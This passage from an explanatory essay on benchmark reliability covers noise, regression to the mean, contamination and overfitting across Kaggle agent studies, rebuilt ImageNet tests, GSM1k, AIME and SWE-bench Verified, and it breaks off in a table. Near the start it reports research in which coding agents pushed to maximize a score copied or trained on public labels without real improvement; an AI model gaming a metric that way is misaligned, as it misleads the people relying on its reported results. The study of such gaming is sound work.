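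To test this, they fixed the division, hid the labels from the agents and graded every model outside the agents' control. On 30 Kaggle competitions, agents that graded themselves reached an average percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. Under the new system, the figures were 71.8 and 76.0. Choosing the final entry by its score on unseen data, rather than by the score that had guided the search, made little difference, which suggests little overfitting to the guiding score. But the new system also guarded against faulty grading code, which had sometimes produced perfect scores, so noise may not explain the whole improvement.

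Hambardzumyan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which choosing entries by their test scores instead of their validation scores raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain must be a winner's curse, since the experiment used the same test to choose the entries and to score them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version of the Ladder on agents running Claude, Anthropic's model. After each attempt, the agents learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. On all eight datasets, they did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores. On the five classification tasks, their validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The smallest of these tests had 5,000 validation examples and 5,000 held-out examples, so the difference has a standard error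 of up to one point, and even the largest gap could be mostly noise.

The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) similarly found that coding agents under pressure to raise a public score often copied the public labels or trained on them, without improving their hidden scores.

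Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that leaked data is now a greater danger than overfitting, and that new competitions are the best protection. They all worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but their evidence includes failures on their own site. In a competition to find alien radio signals, entrants could predict the answers from the files' timestamps. They report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about Kaggle's standard test datasets. An agent with that information could score well on both the public and private parts of an old competition.

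## ImageNet rebuilt: when the new test is itself biased by noise

Unlike Kaggle, most benchmark makers publish the whole test, so anyone who wants a held-out test has to build one later. In 2019 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. Every model scored lower on the new images. Regression to the mean seems to have caused much of the drop, but through how the images were chosen rather than how the models were ranked.

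### How the Berkeley team built new tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of competition on the same test images had produced models that were good only at those images. They rebuilt the tests for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most ImageNet papers report accuracy on 50,000 photographs whose labels are public, so developers can tune their models to those photographs.

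For CIFAR-10, the team picked about 2,000 new pictures from the same collection as the old ones. They also matched the search keywords, so that stealth bombers, for example, made up the same share of the airplanes as before.

ImageNet was harder to copy. The team downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the main source of the original test. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the photographs that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test photographs, which gave the team selection frequencies for both sets.

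Within each class, the team sorted the original photographs into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had frequencies between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The new test had 10,000 photographs with an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the originals, so it looked slightly easier, if anything.

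The team then rescored 34 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 67 ImageNet classifiers, and all of them did worse. On CIFAR-10 they lost between 3 and 15 percentage points. On ImageNet the average loss was about 12 points, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order hardly changed, and no classifier moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet.

### Why luck among the leaders cannot explain the fall

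The trailing models fell too, often by more than the leaders, whereas selection on noise would have made the trailing models rise. The ImageNet leader lost 10.7 points, while AlexNet, a much older network near the bottom of the list, lost 12.5.

The fall was also far too large to be regression to the mean. At 83% accuracy, the standard error on 50,000 photographs is about 0.17 points, while the neural networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The reliability was therefore above 0.998, and the retest formula predicts a loss of about a hundredth of a point for the leader. Even if all 67 classifiers had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner's curse would have been only about 0.4 points.

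The top four models on the old test were versions of two designs, and luck may have decided their order. They scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on that test and between 72.1% and 72.2% on the new one, where the model that had ranked fourth came first.

Overfitting was a more serious suspect. Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = overfitting to the old test + difference in difficulty + sampling noise

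A single model's drop in score could come from overfitting or from a harder test, so it helps to compare many models. Developers had tuned later models to the old test for longer, so overfitting should have made the newest and best models fall furthest. Instead, better models fell less, with each extra point on the old test corresponding to 1.11 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 test. This agrees with the Kaggle study, which also found little overfitting. But Recht and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

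A harder test would produce this pattern. In a simple model that the team proposes, every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If all the images become harder by the same amount, d, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

Here Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For CIFAR-10, a value of d = 0.47 fits well:

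| Classifier's place on the old test | Old accuracy (%) | Predicted new accuracy (%) | Actual new accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 98.4 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| 23rd | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 34th (last) | 83.3 | 69.0 | 67.9 |

The same increase in difficulty explains both a 3-point loss and a 15-point loss, because a classifier that is nearly always right has few borderline images that it could start getting wrong. The increase also leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. The slopes above 1 therefore don't necessarily mean that better models cope better with new images.

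The team showed how much difficulty matters by building two more ImageNet tests from the same candidates:

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency (%) | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 93 | +2.1 |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs changed the average score by 14 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models struggle with slightly harder images. But they could not explain why the matched test was harder even though its selection frequency was as high as the original's.

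### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the difference to the small number of workers. A selection frequency based on ten people's choices is a noisy estimate of the true frequency, the share of all such workers who would select the photograph. The original photographs had already passed a quality check when researchers built ImageNet, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr.

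Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph: clear ones, which 90% of all workers would select, and doubtful ones, which 60% would select. Take 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 candidates, show each to ten workers, and keep those that exactly eight workers select:

| | Original photographs | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 900 | 300 |
| Clear photographs with eight votes | 174 | 58 |
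| Doubtful photographs | 100 | 700 |
| Doubtful photographs with eight votes | 12 | 85 |
| Average true frequency of those with eight votes | 88% | 72% |

Both groups have an observed frequency of 80%, but most of the originals with eight votes are clear photographs that were a little unlucky, while most of the candidates with eight votes are doubtful ones that were lucky. If ten new workers judged the images, each group's frequency would move towards the average of the set it came from.

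Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

In their simplest mathematical model, the new test is a mixture of properly matched photographs and unfiltered candidates. The properly matched share is

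n / (n + c)

where n is the number of workers per photograph and c is larger when the candidates are more alike. This share is the same as the reliability of the candidates' selection frequencies. If c is 4, it is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty, and it never quite reaches 100%.

The Berkeley team calculated the 73% average from the same votes it had used to choose the photographs, so the average could not reveal the problem. Kruger and Dunning's charts involve the same double-dipping, with students instead of photographs. Luck in those votes affected which photographs were chosen, and this made the test harder for every classifier. The classifiers' own luck contributed almost nothing to their lower scores.

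### Counting the votes again

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures were higher than in 2019, perhaps because the researchers paid the workers more and screened them. But the new photographs, which had been two points ahead in 2019, were now more than four points behind. The workers did not know which set a photograph came from, so the changed conditions should not have favoured either set.

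The 2019 votes showed signs of the same bias. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per candidate and kept the rest for checking. The chosen photographs averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them and 69% on the others. Using fewer votes also made the test harder. The models lost an average of about 12 points when the matching used ten votes and about 14 points when it used five.

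They then estimated how the models would have scored if the matching had used true frequencies. To do this, they gave each new photograph a weight, so that every level of selection frequency counted as much as it does in the original test:

corrected accuracy = sum over all frequencies s of (accuracy on new photographs with frequency s) × (share of original photographs with frequency s)

Using the frequencies from the 40 new workers reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so this correction is too small. The researchers then used the jackknife, which leaves out one worker at a time to estimate how the result would change with unlimited workers, and the loss fell to 4.6 points. Finally, they fitted curves to the unseen true frequencies, treating each vote as a random draw, and got 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

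By that last estimate, the biased matching explains 8.1 points, or about 70%, of the original fall. Six of those points come from the new votes alone, and the rest depend on statistical assumptions. The direction of the bias is more certain than its size, because the check on the 2019 votes found a gap of only two points in selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the average gap does not determine the loss in accuracy, and that the 2019 data have too few votes per photograph for a reliable estimate.

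The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, real differences between the photographs, or more bias in the matching. Such bias could arise because some workers accept almost anything, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. Also, two groups of workers had accepted the original photographs, several years apart, while only one group had accepted the new ones.

The correction weakens one argument against overfitting. In this analysis, the slope between old and new ImageNet accuracy falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less accuracy on the new test. However, they still do not lose noticeably more, which they would if tuning had produced most of their progress.

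The closest thing to a reply was *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), who included all four Berkeley researchers. They trained five people to label photographs from both tests. The people were equally accurate on both, while every model did worse on the new one. Since the new photographs were no harder for trained people, the models' lower accuracy suggests a real weakness.

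But this does not contradict the statistical explanation. Ordinary workers may fail to select an unusual photograph that a trained person identifies correctly, and models may get the same photograph wrong. Noisy matching would let more such photographs into the test, which would lower the models' accuracy.

### How far rankings carry over

The Berkeley team tried to copy ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, and Shirali tested models on images that differ more from the original. They recreated ImageNet by searching captions, without anyone choosing images by eye. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on these images. Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing by eye had filled ImageNet with stereotypical pictures of each class.

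In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could. It has 1,000 unrelated classes, none of them in ImageNet, and a program chose the images by their captions. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 362,880.

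This is strong evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real. It is weaker evidence about close rivals, because the nine designs span about a decade of research and many differ widely in accuracy. It also comes from designs retrained on new data, whereas a leaderboard reader usually wants to know how a finished model will do.

A recent experiment with finished models also found a stable ranking. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) searched for the combination of objects and backgrounds that image classifiers found hardest. That combination lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on the photographs used in the search and by 6.6 points on new ones, but it did not reverse any classifier's reliable lead over another. The smaller drop on new photographs is consistent with selection on noise, although the two averages cover slightly different groups of classifiers.

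Rankings carry over less well when the new task is very different or the models score similarly. Salaudeen and Hardt cite work by Kornblith and colleagues in which ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with accuracy on some small, older datasets, but the exact order of the models did not fully carry over. *LOVM* (2023) found that ImageNet scores did not reflect how the ranking of models that combine images and text changed from one dataset to another.

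Faulty labels can also make it harder to rank the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled the test photographs and found that scores on the old and new labels agreed closely for weaker models but less closely for the best ones. Some of the best models' answers that had been marked wrong were better than the official labels.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly produce reliable rankings, not reliable scores. But he does not expect rankings of language models to be as stable as ImageNet's. Developers train these models on different and often undisclosed data, so one model may have had more practice at the test than another. Many language model benchmarks also combine rankings from several tasks, and adding a weak model can then reorder the leaders even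 if their answers stay the same.

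## Mathematics tests rewritten or renewed: GSM8K and AIME

When a model does worse on new questions, the drop is more likely to be luck if the test is short. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, has 1,319 test questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has 30 problems a year. A fall of eight percentage points could easily be luck on AIME but is unlikely to be on GSM8K.

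### A new copy of GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the Berkeley ImageNet study by building a matched test, GSM1k. The final version has 1,205 problems. Their company, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write, solve and check the problems without help from language models.

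Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other workers then solved the new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Models tend to struggle with large numbers, so the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The checks on difficulty were less thorough. Workers who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Workers solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. The new test may therefore be slightly easier, but with such small numbers, a modest difference in either direction is possible. The team also tested two models whose training data predated GSM8K, and both models did about equally well on the two tests. But one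 of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, so its score could hardly have been lower on GSM1k.

The full results cover 63 models from 2024 or earlier. These are some of them:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 | −4.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 | −4.5 |
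| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 | −3.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 |

The paper's first version reported falls of up to 13 points, but in the revised version the largest is 8. Scores fell for every model in Microsoft's Phi family and every model from the French company Mistral except its largest. The pattern was weaker in the Yi, Xwin-Math, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests.

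### Why luck and difficulty do not explain the falls

With this many questions, the standard error of one score is between 1 and 1.5 points for most models. The standard error of the difference between a model's scores on the two tests is about 1.6 points if it scores 80% and 2.0 if it scores 50%. Yi-6B-Chat's score fell by four times this standard error.

Bad luck explains part of the largest fall among the 63 models, but not all of it. If only luck separated the two tests, the largest fall would be about 2.3 standard errors on average, but eight models fell by more than three.

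Regression to the mean would also have lowered the leaders' scores, but only slightly. The models' GSM8K scores ranged from 1% to 93%, so the test's reliability was very high, and the retest formula predicts that GPT-4o, in first place, would lose less than a tenth of a point. The top five models lost an average of 0.2 points. The large drops were among models further down the table, whose scores would have barely changed if the cause were selection on noise.

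The explanation that the new test is harder doesn't fit the results either. Math-Shepherd and Claude 3 Opus had similar scores on GSM8K, so harder questions should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. Instead, Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points and Claude 3 Opus's rose by 2.2.

That leaves overfitting to GSM8K, most obviously through contamination. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test, since models usually give a higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to fall further, but the rank correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

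Several models broke the pattern. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B gave the text the lowest and the highest probabilities of any model, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points, although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training, which rewarded correct steps, leaked the reasoning behind GSM8K's answers but not the problems themselves. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability, but their scores hardly fell. Their developers had published the training data and found only a few GSM8K problems in it.

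Developers can also overfit to GSM8K without any leak, by training on many problems of the same style or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test. The data cannot distinguish these causes from contamination.

The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers cleaned the training data, or because a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even the models whose scores dropped kept most of their accuracy, and Phi-3 Medium solved 82.5% of the new problems.

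### Thirty problems a year

AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median student solves four to six of the 15, according to the *AIME* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models.

On 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points. By the usual formula, a model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 9.1 points in a single run. Comparing one year with the next combines two such errors:

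√(9.1² + 9.1²) ≈ 12.9

Suppose a model scores 60% on AIME 2024 and 45% on AIME 2025. That 15-point drop is little more than one standard error. The model would have to fall by about 25 points before luck became an unlikely explanation.

These figures somewhat overstate the noise. The formula is for randomly drawn problems, but each exam runs from easy to hard, so exams from different years are more alike than random sets of problems would be.

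### More runs do not add problems

Laboratories usually deal with the noise by running the test many times and reporting the average. As in Miller's example, this reduces only the noise from a model's inconsistent answers. Let pᵢ be a model's chance of solving problem i, p the average of these chances, and n the number of problems. The variance of a single run then has two parts:

p(1 − p)/n = var(pᵢ)/n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n

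The first part comes from the choice of problems and the second from the model's inconsistency, so averaging K runs divides only the second part by K.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran many small open models ten times each, changing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, each time. One of them, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs.

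The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run at that score. Subtracting the variance due to inconsistency, which has a standard error of 4.8 points, leaves a standard error of about 6.7 points due to the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs therefore lowers the total standard error only from 8.3 points to 6.9, and a thousand runs would not bring it below 6.7.

Some error bars don't account for this. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) collect four answers to each problem and calculate the margin as if they had 120 separate problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 95.0% on AIME 2025 with a margin of 3.9 points. If its four answers to each problem always agreed, the margin would be 7.8 points, so the right figure lies between the two. By contrast, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) collects 50 answers per problem but counts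 problems, not answers, when it tests for significance.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is clearest when a model gets a perfect score. A model that solves every problem on a 30-problem test gets a standard error of zero, although a model with a true score of 95% would solve all 30 about one time in five.

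Comparing two models on the same problems cancels the luck they share. Wang finds that in the best cases this can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. A narrow lead can still depend on a single problem. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's board with 98.13%, and the next two models had 96.88%. Vals AI runs each model eight times on each of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, so the lead was six answers out of 480. One problem that the leader always solved and a rival solved twice in eight tries would account for all of it.

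### Seeds, settings and machines

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that a model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 15 percentage points across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed. They call figures of this size standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot exceed 9.1 percentage points, so the figures are probably ranges.

Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8 points. Some of that 8-point difference must be luck, because with ten runs on each of five clusters, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst clusters.

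This much variation makes it easy to report progress that has not happened. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7%, but the expected score of its best run out of ten is about 36%. A researcher who retrained the model without improving it and then published the best of ten runs would appear to have raised its score by seven points.

Several published gains shrank or disappeared in the reruns. The three OpenRS models were made by training R1-Distill-1.5B further, with reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests. In the reruns, they averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, indistinguishable from the starting model's 28.7%. The evidence here points to noise and mismatched settings, since the original evaluations and the reruns used the same problems.

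### What happened to the gains on AIME 2025

Other models made real gains on AIME 2024 that did not carry over to the next year's test. Most of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that this training tends to overfit. They found that gains held up better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model.

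But AIME 2025 was also harder for nearly every model they tested, including the untrained starting models. The ImageNet section described a simple way to allow for this, which assumes that every problem became harder by the same amount. The starting model's two scores give the size of the increase, and the increase then predicts how the trained model should do:

| Trained model | Method | AIME 2024 (%) | Predicted for AIME 2025 (%) | Actual AIME 2025 (%) |
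|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 21.1 | 26.0 |
| OpenThinker2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.0 | 41.4 | 41.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues singled out FastCuRL, among other models, for overfitting. Its gain over the starting model shrank from 7.6 points to 4.7, but harder problems explain part of the drop, and the remaining 2 points are within the noise.

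LIMR is a stronger case. It gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost about 1 point on AIME 2025, ending up 7 points below the prediction. With ten runs on each year's test, inconsistent answers are unlikely to have caused this shortfall. Still, 7 points is about two problems out of 30, and different problems could have removed the gap.

OpenThinker2 did as well on AIME 2025 as predicted, but its results on other tests suggest overfitting. It beat OpenThinker by a wide margin on AIME but scored 6.7 points below it on MATH500 and 8.7 points below it on OlympiadBench. OpenThinker2's developers had not reported results for those two tests in their announcement, which led Hochlehnert and colleagues to suspect that the developers had chosen the training data with the reported tests in mind.

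### MathArena and the contamination of AIME 2024

Balunovic and colleagues, who run the MathArena leaderboard at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, test models on new contests within hours or days of the event. A model released before a contest cannot have trained on its problems.

One check for contamination compared the models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to allow for difficulty. If the score that put a student in the top 1% fell by five points between the two years, the score of a model at that level should also have fallen by about five. Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicts, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher than predicted.

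A difference of 10 to 20 points is not much for a single model, because even with four runs a year, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 10 points for a model in the middle of the range. The number of models above the line is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If AIME 2024 happened to have more problems that suit language models better than students, every model would rise above the line.

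Two further results suggest contamination. Balunovic and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they made the same comparison for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so less likely to be in training data. QwQ-32B-Preview also stood some 20 points or more above most other models, which shared luck cannot explain. Contamination is therefore the most likely cause for that model and a plausible partial cause for the rest.

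However, the problems in a new contest are not always new. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight AIME 2025 problems, most of them easy, had already appeared online in a similar form.

Removing the leaked problems from an old contest can leave few problems to test on. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) checked 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 against DAPO, a popular training set for mathematics, and found that 53 overlapped. After removing these and two others, it had only two problems left from 2022 and four from 2023.

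### Luck among the leaders

MathArena's results also contain a clear case of regression to the mean. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 took place in the same month, and Balunovic and colleagues ran about 50 models on both. The top five models on AIME averaged third place there and about ninth on HMMT. GPT-5 went from first to sixth, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 went from third to seventeenth.

The five best models on HMMT, in turn, had an average rank of about eighth on AIME. The fall appears in both directions, as with Galton's parents and children, so a weakness specific to one test, such as developers having trained on AIME, cannot be the whole cause. The two rankings differ partly because of luck in 30 problems and partly because the contests require different things.

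Regression to the mean is strong here because the top models' scores were so close. The top 20 models on AIME 2025 scored between 83% and 95%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, while the noise in each score was between 2.7 and 5.5 points, some of it shared across models. The ranking was much more stable across the full set of models, which scored from 3% to 95%. Over that range, the rank correlations between AIME, HMMT and a third contest were all above 0.8.

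### Scores on the newest problems

By 2026, the best models' scores no longer fell noticeably on a new year's AIME. The MathArena team reports in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, close to the top scores on Vals AI's board for the 2024 and 2025 problems. These results rule out that such models only recall old answers. They are weak evidence about small amounts of contamination, because a model that can solve nearly everything gains almost nothing from having seen the problems. Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models, and the MathArena team no longer considers it useful for telling the best ones apart.

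Contests that require full proofs show the same progress. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2026. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of 42 points the year before. Each contest has only six problems, so the scores can show a change this large but cannot rank models that are similar in ability.

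Scores on research problems are further below the maximum. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of 103 questions that the MathArena team drew from papers from early 2026. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second "First Proof" set, which tests whether AI is useful for research. With ten problems, the standard error of that score is about 15 percentage points.

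Smaller models can still do much worse on new problems, and the cause is harder to identify. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. The paper attributes the gap to unfinished reasoning. The model reached a final answer on 62% of the old problems and 37% of the new ones, and all its final answers to the new problems were correct. But a model may finish an old problem more often because it has partly memorized it, so the difference in finishing rates does not rule out contamination.

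Training gains can carry over to new problems too. *Seirênes* (2026), which describes a method of training models against distracting text, reports that a small Qwen model improved from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026, a gain of just under four problems. The contest was held long after the model's release, so the model could not have learned the answers in its original training.

As contests become too easy, test makers look for problems that models cannot solve, which again means selecting partly on noise. The MathArena team built Apex, a 12-problem test, from the 2025 contest problems that every model it tried in August 2025 had failed. Some of those failures must have been bad luck. If five models each made four attempts at a problem, and each attempt had a 5% chance of success, all twenty would fail 36% of the time. On a rerun, the same models would score slightly above zero without having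 improved. For the same reason, a newer model's lead over them is slightly too large, although a few points matter little when the best score is 80%.

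## SWE-bench Verified: how much of a winning score is luck

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, far more than a mathematics contest, but its leading entries score so similarly that luck still helps decide which comes first. An entry is usually a language model combined with an agent, software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Each task describes a bug or missing feature in one of 12 public Python projects. The entry has to change the code to fix it, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company built the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and filtering out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

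Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck had added to the winning score on the public leaderboard of February 2026, which had 173 entries.

### Drawing smaller tests from the real one

Nobody knows the winner's true score, so nobody can measure its luck directly. Xu and colleagues instead treat the 500 tasks as if they were the whole pool, and draw smaller tests from them. They can then compare the winner of each small test with its known score on all 500 tasks. Their method is the m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m is the number in each draw:

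1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Score and rank all 173 entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because a test of 268 tasks is noisier than one of 500.

In symbols,

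correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the draw − its score on all N tasks)

The winners of the draws beat their own full scores by about 1.5 points on average, which gives a correction of about 1.1 points for first place. The same draws give a correction for each lower place. Each drawn task comes with the results of all 173 entries, so the method preserves the luck that entries share.

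### Why the ordinary bootstrap corrects too little

The ordinary bootstrap draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, which works badly when entries are nearly tied. Suppose two entries are equally good but luck has put one two points ahead. Because the draws come from the real results, its lead averages two points across them. It wins most draws without any more luck, so its average excess is small and the correction is too low.

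Smaller draws are noisier, and the extra noise often overturns a lead of this size. For two equally good entries whose errors follow a normal curve, the correction recovers on average this share of the true inflation:

1 / √(1 + m/N)

The share is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap and 81% for draws of 268 tasks. It approaches 100% as the draws get smaller, but very small draws also overturn real leads. Xu and colleagues chose the draw size, m = N^0.9, before they looked at the results.

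### Thirteen entries in the top tier

Two entries, which used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus with different agents, tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers their scores to 78.3%. The third-place entry solved only two fewer tasks and came first in 26.4% of the draws, compared with 30.5% and 29.0% for the leaders.

Xu and colleagues also gave each entry a range of plausible ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws. For both leaders, it runs from first to sixth. Entries are in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank, which puts 13 entries in the top tier. With ranges that cover 99% of the draws, the top tier grows to 29. The corrections, ranges and tiers make up a report format called RULER, which Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to publish next to the raw ranking.

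In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of these gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. This comparison is rough, since the record that each new leader beat was probably inflated too. A better one is between the gain and the noise in the difference between two entries. That difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points if entries share half of their noise variance, as in the earlier rule of thumb, so a typical record in 2025 was hard to distinguish from luck. But together the gains were too large for luck in the draw of tasks to explain. According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

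The main text gives a correction of 0.90 points for the top score, while an appendix gives 1.12 for first place. These figures are consistent because the method produces a separate correction for each position, and two entries tied for the first two. Each received the average of the two corrections, which implies about 0.68 points for second place. A sole leader would receive the full 1.12.

### Short tests need larger corrections

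Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top score runs from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeds one point in seven of them. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
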